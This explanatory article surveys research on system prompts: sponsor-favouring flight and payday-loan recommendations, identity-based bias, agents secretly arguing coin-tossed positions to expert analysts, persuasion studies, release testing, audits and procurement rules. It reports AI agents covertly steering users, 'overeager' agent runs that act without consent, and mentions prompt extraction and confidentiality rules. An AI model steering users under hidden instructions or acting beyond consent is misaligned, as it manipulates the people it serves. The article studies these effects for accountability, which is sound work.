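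The effect also depends on what the user asks. In two further tests, the researchers told a general assistant to promote certain companies. When the user brought a maths problem that the model could solve by itself, GPT-4o mentioned a sponsored study service in only 4% of its replies. When the user was in financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, the researchers counted promotions of payday loans in all 100 replies from GPT-4o, all 100 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 958 of 1,000 from the open-weight models.

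The payday figures are less certain than they look, because a program counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, even if the reply warned against payday loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and estimated that such errors affected less than 2% of the total, but even a sample of 30 with no errors would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%. They also didn't compare the results with those from a prompt that didn't mention lenders, so some of these replies might have discussed payday loans anyway.

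Users could almost eliminate the effect on flight recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Sponsored recommendations then fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for OpenAI's. A system prompt is supposed to outrank the user, but a neutral table doesn't break an instruction that only encourages the model to favour sponsors. Users who don't know about the sponsorship have less reason to ask for the table.

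An ordinary quality test could miss a change like this. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to serve ads lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%. A travel company that ran such benchmarks could conclude that its new prompt was harmless, even if the prompt had changed half of its flight recommendations.

A test that measures the right outcome can also fail. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, an LLM judge used up its output limit on reasoning and returned no verdicts. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, while the researchers expected about 65% based on the original study. They noticed the fault only because they had a published result to compare with, which a company testing its own new prompt would not have.

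### Telling a model who the user is

A system prompt may also describe the user. A deployer might write that the customers are students, or a memory feature might add details from earlier conversations. Neumann and colleagues tested whether models respond differently when personal information appears in the system prompt rather than in the user's message. They used six commercial models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

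The researchers chose 50 descriptions of people, such as "Christian", "socialist" and "union leader", mostly from categories that European data protection law treats as sensitive. In the first experiment, the user had one of these identities, and the model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups. Repeating this for every identity gave 2,500 descriptions per model and condition.

A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers calculated

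bias = highest negative score for any audience − lowest negative score for any audience.

Suppose that a description of centrists scores highest, at 0.70, when the user is a socialist and lowest, at 0.10, when the user is a Buddhist. The bias for centrists is the difference, 0.60. The researchers averaged the bias over the 50 groups, once with the user's identity in the system prompt and once with it in the user's message. The table gives the first average minus the second, so a positive number means more bias with the identity in the system prompt.

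| Models | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Pro | 0.062 | 0.197 |

The paper reports more bias from system prompts in all six models, though GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. When the researchers hinted at the user's identity through likes, habits and values, the differences were smaller for both Claude models (0.109 and 0.166) and close to zero for Gemini (−0.041 and 0.042).

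Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of centrists illustrate the larger numbers. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model described centrists as defenders of an unequal status quo who only claim to be moderate. When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model described them as lacking the courage to stand up for the nation. When users stated these identities themselves, the model gave both much the same neutral description.

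However, the two conditions differed in wording as well as position. The user's message contained only a statement such as "I am a socialist." The system prompt contained a statement that the model was talking to a socialist and an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that described centrists the way a socialist might was arguably following that instruction. So the experiment shows that a short instruction about the audience can make a model's answers much more partisan, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from placing the instruction in the system prompt.

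Researchers could separate the two by testing each wording in each position. The figures in this table are invented.

| Wording | In the user's message | In the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| States the identity | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Also tells the model to stay true to it | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Here the extra instruction would add 0.25 to 0.28, while moving the text to the system prompt would add only 0.04 to 0.07. The real figures could be quite different. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues moved identical formatting instructions into the system prompt, some models became more likely to follow them and others less likely.

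The measure of bias uses only the highest and lowest of 50 scores, so a single unusual description can raise it considerably. A passage about the discrimination a group faces might also score as negative without being hostile to that group. The published error bars show how much results vary between groups, so they don't show whether the differences could be due to chance.

The second experiment tested decisions by having each model rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, from disaster relief to organ transplants. The identity belonged to the person asking for the ranking, so it had no obvious relevance to who should come first. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

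In an organ transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Four cases form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the order of five of them, so

tau = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

Gemini also answered in a caricature of Black American speech when the identity was in the system prompt, which is a more obvious fault than the change in ranking.

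In five of the six models, all except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than stating it in the user's message. When the identity was hinted at instead of stated, the larger models' rankings moved further if the hint was in the user's message.

These results show that rankings changed, but not that they became less fair, because the scenarios had no agreed correct order. The identities also described the user, not the applicants, so a change in the ranking doesn't show that the model discriminated against applicants from that group. It would be useful to test a trivial fact, such as the user's preference for tea over coffee. If that reordered the cases just as often, the model would be sensitive to small changes in its input generally.

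Whether personal information appears in the system prompt or in the user's message would matter even if the model's answers were the same either way, because users can't see the system prompt. Someone who types that she is a Christian knows what she has told the chatbot and can leave it out next time. If a deployer or a memory feature adds the same fact to the system prompt, she may never learn why her answers differ from her neighbour's.

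### Expert roles and short answers

Many system prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as an experienced lawyer or programmer. This seems to do little for accuracy. In work that began in 2023, Zheng, Pei and Jurgens tested 162 roles on factual questions and found that adding a role to the system prompt generally didn't help. More recently, researchers at the University of Southern California found that the effect depends on the task. According to the title of their preprint, expert personas improve a model's alignment (roughly, how well its answers suit what people want) but damage its accuracy.

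These results make sense if a role mainly changes how a model presents information it already has. Calling the pharmacy's chatbot an expert pharmacist doesn't give it new facts about warfarin. It might still give the answer a more suitable tone, which could be a good reason to keep the line. But a more authoritative tone would be a disadvantage whenever the answer was wrong.

Instructions to be brief can also reduce accuracy. Anthropic found that its word limits for Claude Code caused a 3% drop. This is much smaller than the effect of the sponsorship prompts, but the two figures measure different things. A small average loss of accuracy could matter more than a large change in flight recommendations if the errors included missing warnings about medicines.

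### Instructions to bargain harder

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a rare test of system prompts in transactions over real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Anthropic turned each interview into a system prompt for that person's agent. The agents then bargained with each other over the employees' belongings without consulting anyone. In the version that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

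Some employees asked for a friendly negotiator and others for an aggressive one. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, and those that sold fetched about $6 more. But aggressive sellers had also asked for about $26 more on average, and after adjusting for this, the $6 gap fell to about $1. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than the others. Anthropic gives no significance test for the unadjusted $6 gap, and none of the other effects was statistically significant.

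The choice of model had a clearer effect. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 or the more capable Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12.

The agents did follow their instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character through its listings and negotiations. This changed its tone completely, but there is no evidence that it got him better prices.

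Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. There is good evidence that the model mattered, but weaker evidence that the instructions had little effect. Calculations from the published statistics suggest that aggressive selling could have changed the chance of a sale by about −8 to +18 percentage points. Aggressive buying could have saved more than $3 per item or cost more than $4. The possible saving is larger than the measured advantage of having Opus as a buyer.

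Anthropic also assigned the models at random, but the employees chose their own instructions. People who asked for aggressive agents may have owned more valuable things or been less willing to compromise on price. A fairer test would give each person's agent a friendly prompt in one version of the market and an aggressive prompt in another. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

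### Which instructions have large effects

The table collects the main results. They are in different units, so a larger number doesn't always mean a more important effect.

| What changed | Where | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to favour sponsors (Maier and colleagues) | System prompt | 46.9% of recommendations sponsored; no figure without the encouragement |
| Request for a neutral table (Maier and colleagues) | User's message | Sponsored recommendations down from 46.9% to 1.0% |
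| Consent block removed, Sonnet 4.6 (Qu and colleagues) | User's message | Overeager runs up from 3.9% to 15.8% |
| OpenHands replaced by Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 (Qu and colleagues) | Whole product | Overeager runs up from 1.1% to 27.7% |
| Identity moved and reworded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Neumann and colleagues) | System prompt instead of user's message | Range of negative sentiment up by 0.335 |
| Instruction to serve ads (*Ads that Talk Back*) | Prompt | Certain benchmark scores down by about 2% |
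| Aggressive selling (Anthropic) | System prompt | Chance of a sale up by 5.2 points, possibly by chance |

The largest effects mostly come from instructions about choices the model could easily make either way, such as which flight to recommend or whether to delete a file. Telling a model to be an expert or to negotiate hard doesn't give it any new means of getting a better result, so the instruction may change little if the model was already trying to answer correctly or get a good price.

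This explanation fits the results, but it comes from comparing very different experiments, and nobody has tested it directly. It would be easy to test in a market like Anthropic's by comparing the instructions "bargain hard" and "never accept less than $50 for the bicycle". If the explanation is right, the second instruction should change the prices of completed sales more, although it might also leave more bicycles unsold.

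The results carry over to newer models unevenly. Sponsorship still influences some recent ones. Qwen3.6-35B, released in April 2026, recommended the expensive flight 73% of the time. But GPT-4o did so in only 45% of Maier and colleagues' trials, compared with about 71% implied by the original study. They suspect that OpenAI had updated the model in between. The bias results are harder to extend because all six models date from 2024. The larger model in each of the three families showed the bigger difference, but that doesn't establish that later models would show an even bigger one.

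System prompt edits that repair a model's faults may lose their value as models improve, as Kiro found when it retested its changes on a newer model. Instructions that serve the deployer's interests, such as promoting a sponsor, don't become redundant in this way, because greater capability alone wouldn't lead a model to do these things unprompted. If newer models also follow system prompts more reliably, such instructions could become more effective, unless developers train models to resist them.

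## What prompts change in the people who use the system

A system prompt can change what people decide even when every answer looks acceptable. Suppose the pharmacy chain tells its chatbot to recommend the chain's own brand whenever two products would suit the customer equally well. A pharmacist who reads 500 answers would find no fault, because every recommended product is suitable. Counting the recommendations would reveal the preference, but not how many buyers of the chain's brand would otherwise have chosen something cheaper. The chain would also have to study its customers to learn that.

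### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on this kind of influence, with experts instead of customers. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption with 50 professional analysts who used Claude Code.

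The analysts had experience in causal inference, which is working out from data whether one thing causes another. They evaluated an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board had set a threshold of about a 3–4% gain in productivity, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the study.

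Each analyst also had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes several of them. Analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare the farms' results after adjusting for other differences, or compare how much the results had changed over time (difference-in-differences). They also chose whether to estimate the effect for all farms or only for those enrolled, and how to weight the data.

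For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The researchers instructed the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it. The analysts didn't know about this, much like people using a product with a hidden system prompt.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions about method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to cover to 92% on how to measure productivity, according to the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel.

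About 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it, and only about 14% chose it when the agent favoured the other. The difference is 72 percentage points, so the effect is larger than a gap of 36 points suggests. If nobody chose an option just because the agent opposed it, the coin toss determined about 72% of these decisions, and the other 28% would have been the same whichever option the agent favoured.

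Analysts who stated a preference before the agent argued for its own switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

### How a choice of method becomes a recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. In the researchers' main model, which adjusts for some of the participants' characteristics, the effect is 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent had no influence. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reports that the p-value is 0.037 without the adjustment and that both tests were one-sided.

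A one-sided test counts only results in the direction the researchers predicted. Counting both directions would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.14 and 0.07, and neither would then be below the usual threshold of 0.05. The agent may well have swayed some recommendations directly, but 50 people are too few to be sure.

Herdagdelen and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the analysts having a numerical estimate by then, and a threshold to compare it with. But the agent had already influenced how they produced the estimate. Suppose the programme persuades farmers to buy more fertiliser, so that their yield per hectare rises by 5% but their yield per dollar spent rises by only 2%. The programme passes the board's threshold if the analyst measures yield per hectare, but fails if the analyst measures yield per dollar. An agent that favoured one measure could determine the recommendation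 without mentioning it.

The results fit this explanation. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme from the agent's preferences on method alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating with new participants. If it holds up, a company could still find a prompt's effect by testing only final decisions, but could miss it by reading only the agent's final advice.

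### What the analysts said about their own decisions

The analysts' own judgments were a poor guide to how much the agent had influenced them. Of those who answered the closing questionnaire, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced this group about as much as it had influenced those who said it had taken the lead. Analysts who had followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as everyone else.

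When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks, because people asked to justify a method naturally give the reasons for it, not where they first heard them. An analyst who learned the same argument from a textbook probably wouldn't mention the textbook. The analysts also recalled most of their decisions accurately.

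However, other research gives reasons to distrust people's accounts of what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the estate agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

People may also fail to notice a disadvantage because they never see the alternative. In Anthropic's office market, employees whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse prices and did not notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. That experiment varied the model, not the prompt, but a customer whose chatbot has an unfavourable prompt is just as unlikely to see the result she would have got with a different one. A satisfaction survey would probably miss both problems.

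Expertise may not help much either. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably affect how much the agent influenced an analyst. But the study had only 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial shows that an agent's preferences can influence experts, but ordinary prompts may influence them less. The researchers deliberately strengthened the preferences so that they could measure the effect. They tested only one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8.

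A deployer might not need such explicit instructions to produce a slant. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave a coding agent a belief about the answer without asking for any particular result, and its analysis shifted towards that belief. But models may resist some kinds of pressure. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that Claude explicitly refused to pick the most compelling finding, but cautions that Claude models could still choose analyses by their results.

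The trial also had no neutral agent. It compared agents that favoured opposite options, so it can't show what the analysts would have chosen with an agent that presented both sides or gave no opinion. Most might have measured yield per hectare anyway, in which case an agent that favoured that measure would have changed few decisions and one that favoured the other would have changed many.

Another 11 analysts worked without an agent, but they can't fill this gap because they chose not to use one and had less experience on average. Six of the 11 made serious errors in their methods, compared with three of the 50 who used Claude Code. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. The agent may have helped, but the difference in experience could also explain these figures.

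### Instructions to persuade

The largest experiments on instructed persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. They varied the models' instructions and training, and measured how much people's opinions changed.

Prompting made the models up to 27% more persuasive, and training them for persuasion made them up to 51% more so. These percentages are relative, so if a model with a basic prompt moved people's opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 27% improvement would raise that to about 10 points. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

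Training can therefore increase persuasiveness more than prompting can, but far more people can write a prompt than train a model. The 27% also leaves out part of what a prompt can do, because the basic prompt already told the model to be persuasive. To measure the full effect of an instruction to persuade, researchers would need to compare it with a prompt that asks the model to discuss the issue without taking a side.

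### Is it harmful to follow good advice?

TecnoAndroid points out that people can follow a convincing and methodologically sound argument without giving up their intellectual autonomy. This is a fair reply to the more alarming accounts of the analyst trial. Both options were defensible, so the analysts who agreed with the agent weren't making mistakes. Many of them may have had no firm view before they started the work, and people often want a recommendation with reasons from a knowledgeable colleague. The researchers don't argue against using AI agents.

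Advice is also sometimes meant to change users' behaviour. If the pharmacy's chatbot recommends speaking to a pharmacist before combining two medicines, and more customers then do so, the prompt is working.

But the analysts heard a strong case for only one side, chosen by a coin toss. Most of those convinced by the argument for yield per hectare would presumably have been equally convinced by the argument for yield per dollar. An analyst who makes a reasonable choice this way has done nothing wrong, but her choice is weaker evidence about the merits of the two methods than the cooperative might think.

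This becomes a bigger problem when many people rely on the same system. If 20 research teams use agents that favour the same method, their matching results may look like 20 independent confirmations. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* quotes the researchers' warning that AI preferences nobody chose could shape important policies and research. Someone does choose the preferences set by a system prompt, and may profit from them. The pharmacy's customers have more reason to object to the hidden instruction about own brands if those products cost more.

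TecnoAndroid also describes research from July 2026 by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 people in five experiments. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say "I don't know". The AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong, and people who saw them said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. These experiments didn't vary a system prompt, but they suggest that a prompt that makes a model answer with a guess instead of "I don't know" could harm users without their noticing, because they would feel more confident.

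### How to test a prompt on people

The pharmacy chain could test the own-brand instruction by randomly assigning customers to different prompts and recording what they buy and how much they pay. Each customer should keep the same prompt throughout, as Kiro's developers did. Random assignment matters because customers who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't, just as the 11 analysts without an agent differed from those with one.

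The chain also needs a neutral prompt, such as one that lists both products and their prices in random order without recommending either. The figures in this table are invented.

| Prompt | Customers who buy the own brand |
|---|---|
| Recommends the own brand | 64% |
| Lists both products | 40% |
| Recommends the other brand | 30% |

The instruction raises own-brand sales by 24 points compared with the neutral prompt. A test like Anthropic's, which compared only opposite preferences, would give a 34-point difference and couldn't show how much of it came from the instruction the chain wants to use.

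Detecting small effects takes many participants. If the true shares were 54% and 36%, as in the analysts' final recommendations, a standard two-sided test would need about 230 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For shares of 50% and 55%, it would need about 3,100. A pharmacy chain can find that many customers more easily than a research team can find as many specialists.

As with test scores, the average can hide opposite effects on different people. Kim's *AI can boost your business* describes a trial in Kenya in which researchers gave half of a group of small-business owners a chatbot based on GPT-4. Overall, the chatbot had no statistically significant effect on sales or profits. But businesses that had been doing well improved by more than 15%, while those that had been doing badly got worse by roughly 10%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar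 advice, so reading the chatbot's answers wouldn't have revealed which owners it would hurt. Kim attributes the difference to how well the owners chose the advice that suited them.

Afterwards, the chain should tell participants what the chatbot's instructions were, give them the best case for the other product and ask whether they would still make the same choice. Someone convinced by the original argument might keep her choice, while someone who just went along with the chatbot might change it. Her answer isn't conclusive, because people like to appear consistent, but this question reveals more than asking whether she felt influenced. For advice about medicines, running the whole test on volunteers with invented cases would be safer, because nobody would take the wrong product as a result.

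The same design could test ways to reduce unwanted influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present arguments for both options, or ask for the expert's opinion before giving their own. Their results cast some doubt on the second suggestion, because analysts who had already stated a preference abandoned it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Presenting both sides may work better, but a deployer would need to check that users read both and that the extra text doesn't make them miss a warning.

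## Deciding on release and letting outsiders check

After testing, someone has to decide whether to release the prompt. Outsiders can judge that decision only if the team wrote down in advance which results would stop the release and recorded the test results.

### Setting limits before seeing results

One of van der Maden's interviewees couldn't get an answer on whether a bad score should stop a release. That question is easier to settle before anyone has seen the score, because a team that has spent weeks on a prompt can usually find a reason to accept a bad score afterwards.

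Suppose the pharmacy chain will accept a loss of up to two percentage points on everyday questions in return for better warnings. It could release the new prompt only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies above −2. The earlier results, with 500 and 2,000 cases, would both block the release because their intervals extend below −2. Neither result proves that the loss exceeds two points, but the rule requires evidence that it doesn't.

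If the two prompts are really equally good, and 13% of results change between them as in that example, the chain needs about 2,500 cases for an 80% chance of meeting this rule. It should also fix the number of cases in advance, because a team that keeps adding cases until the interval clears the limit will sometimes release a worse prompt by luck.

Severe harms need a separate limit, so that better answers about opening hours can't make up for missing warnings about blood thinners. If 20,000 customers a month ask about dangerous combinations, a failure rate of one in 1,000 leaves 20 of them without a warning. A limit of one in 10,000 would cut that to two, but the chain would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that it had met the limit. If that much testing is needed, having the software add a fixed warning probably costs less than relying on the prompt.

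### Releasing in stages

Even a prompt that passes should go to a small share of customers first. Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day, and the new prompt causes a serious fault in one conversation in 1,000. Giving the prompt to 1% of customers for a day produces 100 conversations, so the fault has only about a 10% chance of occurring. Giving it to 10% of customers for three days produces 3,000 conversations and raises the chance to 95%. On average, three customers would get a faulty answer during those three days, compared with ten a day after a full release. The length of each stage should therefore depend on the number of conversations rather than days.

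Somebody also has to notice the fault. A customer who never saw a warning has no reason to complain, so pharmacists would need to read the riskiest conversations during the early stages. A staged release can't replace the tests for severe harm, because the first customers bear the risk.

The chain should keep the previous prompt ready to restore, along with the model version, tools and code it ran with. It should also name someone who can restore it without calling a meeting, and decide what would trigger a rollback, such as one confirmed case of a missing warning. xAI blamed obsolete instructions for Grok's hateful posts, so a rollback is only safe if the team restores the right version.

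A new model needs a new release decision even if the prompt stays the same. Kiro already retests its prompts with every new model. Since companies also update models without renaming them, the chain could run a few hundred fixed cases every day and investigate any shift in the results.

System prompts would be harder to control if models rewrote them. Neumann and colleagues describe a proposal called system prompt learning, in which a model writes its own instructions based on what has worked. If the instructions changed after every conversation, no test result would apply to the version in use. A deployer could let the model draft changes but test them in batches before releasing them.

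### When a fix can't wait

If a chatbot is telling people to take a dangerous dose, the company shouldn't wait two weeks for a full evaluation. It should first consider restoring the old prompt or switching off the faulty feature, since either is more predictable than new wording. The company can add a new sentence to the prompt before full testing if neither option would stop the harm, the sentence is easy to withdraw, and its likely side effects are much less serious than the harm.

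Urgent fixes still leave time for some testing. Rerunning a few hundred saved conversations may take only minutes and would catch an edit that makes the chatbot refuse every question about medicines. A second person should also approve the edit.

The record of an emergency edit can be short, covering the exact wording, the time, the harm the edit addresses, who approved it, and which tests the team ran and skipped. It should also give the date the edit will expire unless it passes the full tests. Otherwise the edit can easily become permanent, because nobody wants to be responsible for removing it.

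### What the record should contain

A validation record should let an outsider see what the team tested, repeat at least some of the tests, and disagree with the release decision. In this invented example, the chain has improved its compromise prompt and tested it on new cases.

| Entry | Pharmacy chatbot, prompt version 14 |
|---|---|
| Change and reason | Replaces the 40-word limit with short answers plus danger signs, because version 13 left out warnings |
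| What ran | Full text of both prompts, dated model version, settings, tools and saved web pages |
| Limits, set on 2 March | Everyday questions: interval wholly above −2 points. Dangerous combinations: no missing warnings in 3,000 trials. Named groups: no drop of more than 5 points |
| Cases and criteria | 2,600 everyday questions from customer messages; pharmacists wrote the criteria for medicines |
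| Everyday results, 20 March | 88% passed with version 13 and 89% with version 14; interval for the change −0.3 to +2.3 points |
| Dangerous combinations | No missing warnings in 3,000 trials with the software's fixed list; 41 without it |
| Results by group | Five or more medicines: 84% to 88%. Questions in Polish: 80% to 71% |
| Who the chain consulted | 60 customers, 12 pharmacists and 8 carers |
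| What changed as a result | Carers asked for a phone number beside each warning, and the chain added one. It rejected a request to hide repeated warnings, because customers may be asking for someone else |
| Known failures and gaps | Answers about opening hours are often too long; nobody tested spoken questions |
| Decision | Release to 10% of customers for 3,000 conversations. Customers who write in Polish keep version 13 with the fixed list |
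| Next test | When the model changes, or by 20 September |

The record has to describe the whole product, as the row on dangerous combinations shows. The prompt alone failed the limit, and only the fixed list made the release acceptable. If somebody later removed that list to tidy up the answers, they could learn from the record why it was there.

An outsider would also want evidence that the team set its limits before it saw the results. The company could publish a cryptographic hash of the limits on 2 March. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes. When the company later hands over the document, an auditor can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has edited the limits.

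### What outsiders can check today

People outside a company usually can't get such a record. They can read a prompt if the company publishes it, but the published text may be incomplete, as with Anthropic's and xAI's.

Extracted prompts may also be incomplete, because the chatbot could be leaving out the same passage each time. Getting the same text in 20 separate conversations is good reason to think it isn't a random invention, but it doesn't show that the text is complete. In *Position is Power*, Neumann and colleagues point out that companies tell models to keep their prompts confidential, which makes the models' own accounts of them unreliable. Their example is a prompt that Microsoft's Azure service suggests to deployers, which tells the model to decline requests for its rules because they "are confidential and permanent".

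Even with an accurate copy of the developer's prompt, a researcher doesn't know what the deployer added or what a memory feature inserted about the user.

Outsiders can test a chatbot's behaviour without seeing its system prompt. They could put 500 questions to the live chatbot every week and check whether its answers on immigration or medicines had shifted. They couldn't tell whether a new prompt or a new model caused the shift, but the company would have to take the finding seriously either way.

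### Bringing prompts into audits

Neumann and colleagues propose that auditors, who currently examine training data, mechanisms and outputs, should also examine system prompts. They argue that prompt audits must suit the setting, because what counts as fair differs between applications. They also call for more research on fairness in different contexts, transparent access so that stakeholders can review prompts, and clear procedures for handling complaints. They don't specify what this access should include.

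Their account of the supply chain suggests some of it. When a chatbot treats a group unfairly, a deployer can't tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier company's prompt, or the two together. Suppose an auditor could run the same model with each combination of prompts and got these invented results.

| Prompts in use | Unfair answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4% |
| Developer's only | 5% |
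| Deployer's only | 6% |
| Both | 15% |

Separately, the prompts add one point and two points, so if their effects added up, the two together would produce 7%. The other eight points come from the interaction between them. An auditor who read only the two texts might find nothing wrong with either.

To run this test, the auditor needs the complete text that reaches the model, including tool descriptions and anything from memory, and must be able to remove one layer at a time. A dated version history would show which prompt was live when a complaint arose. The auditor also needs some proof that the text supplied is the text in use, which could perhaps come from comparing it with a random sample of the company's logs. Much of this has to come from the developer, so a deployer can't arrange a full audit alone.

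Neumann and colleagues ask but do not settle whether a company should be accountable only for its own prompt or also for how that prompt interacts with other prompts. It seems fair to expect a deployer to test the combination it releases, but it can test reliably only if the developer tells it when the hidden prompt layer changes.

### What the law asks for

Neumann, Pi and Singh write that some jurisdictions require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance. The US federal rules are weaker and apply only to what the government buys.

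*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order issued in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Under the second principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. They don't have to disclose the prompt specifically, and the order doesn't require them to test it.

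The White House budget office (OMB) put the order into practice that December. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lists what agencies must request from every vendor: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report biased outputs. System prompts aren't on that list, but an agency that wants more assurance may ask for them, particularly for instructions about what to do when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It may also ask for the results and methods of bias tests, such as pairs of politically opposed questions, and for any prompt a vendor added to a model it didn't develop.

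The memo therefore makes both disclosing and evaluating prompts optional, although the cards often contain general benchmark scores. According to the memo, what an agency can learn when it buys through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

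The newest rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal purchasing agency, which took effect on 19 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A June draft had expressly prohibited contractors from introducing partisan bias through system prompts, training data and other methods. The final version instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

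The clause gives the government more power to evaluate models. Contractors must supply documentation and testing methods on request, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can also run its own automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend use of a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told FedScoop that she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Her objection is serious, because a contractor can't set a sensible release limit for something nobody has defined.

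Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about changes that materially increase bias, weaken safety guardrails or make answers less truthful, FedScoop reports. This wording seems to cover a prompt edit with those effects, but a contractor that doesn't test its edits may not know it has something to report. Seven days is also a long time for a serious fault, since Grok's faulty update did its harm in 16 hours. Contractors must give 30 days' notice before replacing the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). That would give an agency time to rerun its tests.

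The European Union's AI Act applies to private use too. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to inform deployers about a model's capabilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, including with simulated attacks. These duties don't specifically mention system prompts, but developers of systemic-risk models who sign the Act's accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to include the system prompt in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report goes to the regulator, not the public, and it wouldn't cover a prompt that a pharmacy chain wrote for its own chatbot.

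### Reasons for secrecy, and ways around them

The usual argument for keeping a prompt secret is security. Neumann and colleagues accept that secrecy can help to prevent prompt injection and stop users from finding ways around safety rules. Someone who knows that a chatbot refuses questions containing certain words can avoid those words. But secrecy probably deters casual misuse more than serious attacks, because people regularly extract prompts. A company should therefore assume that a determined attacker will read its prompt, and should keep passwords and customer records out of it.

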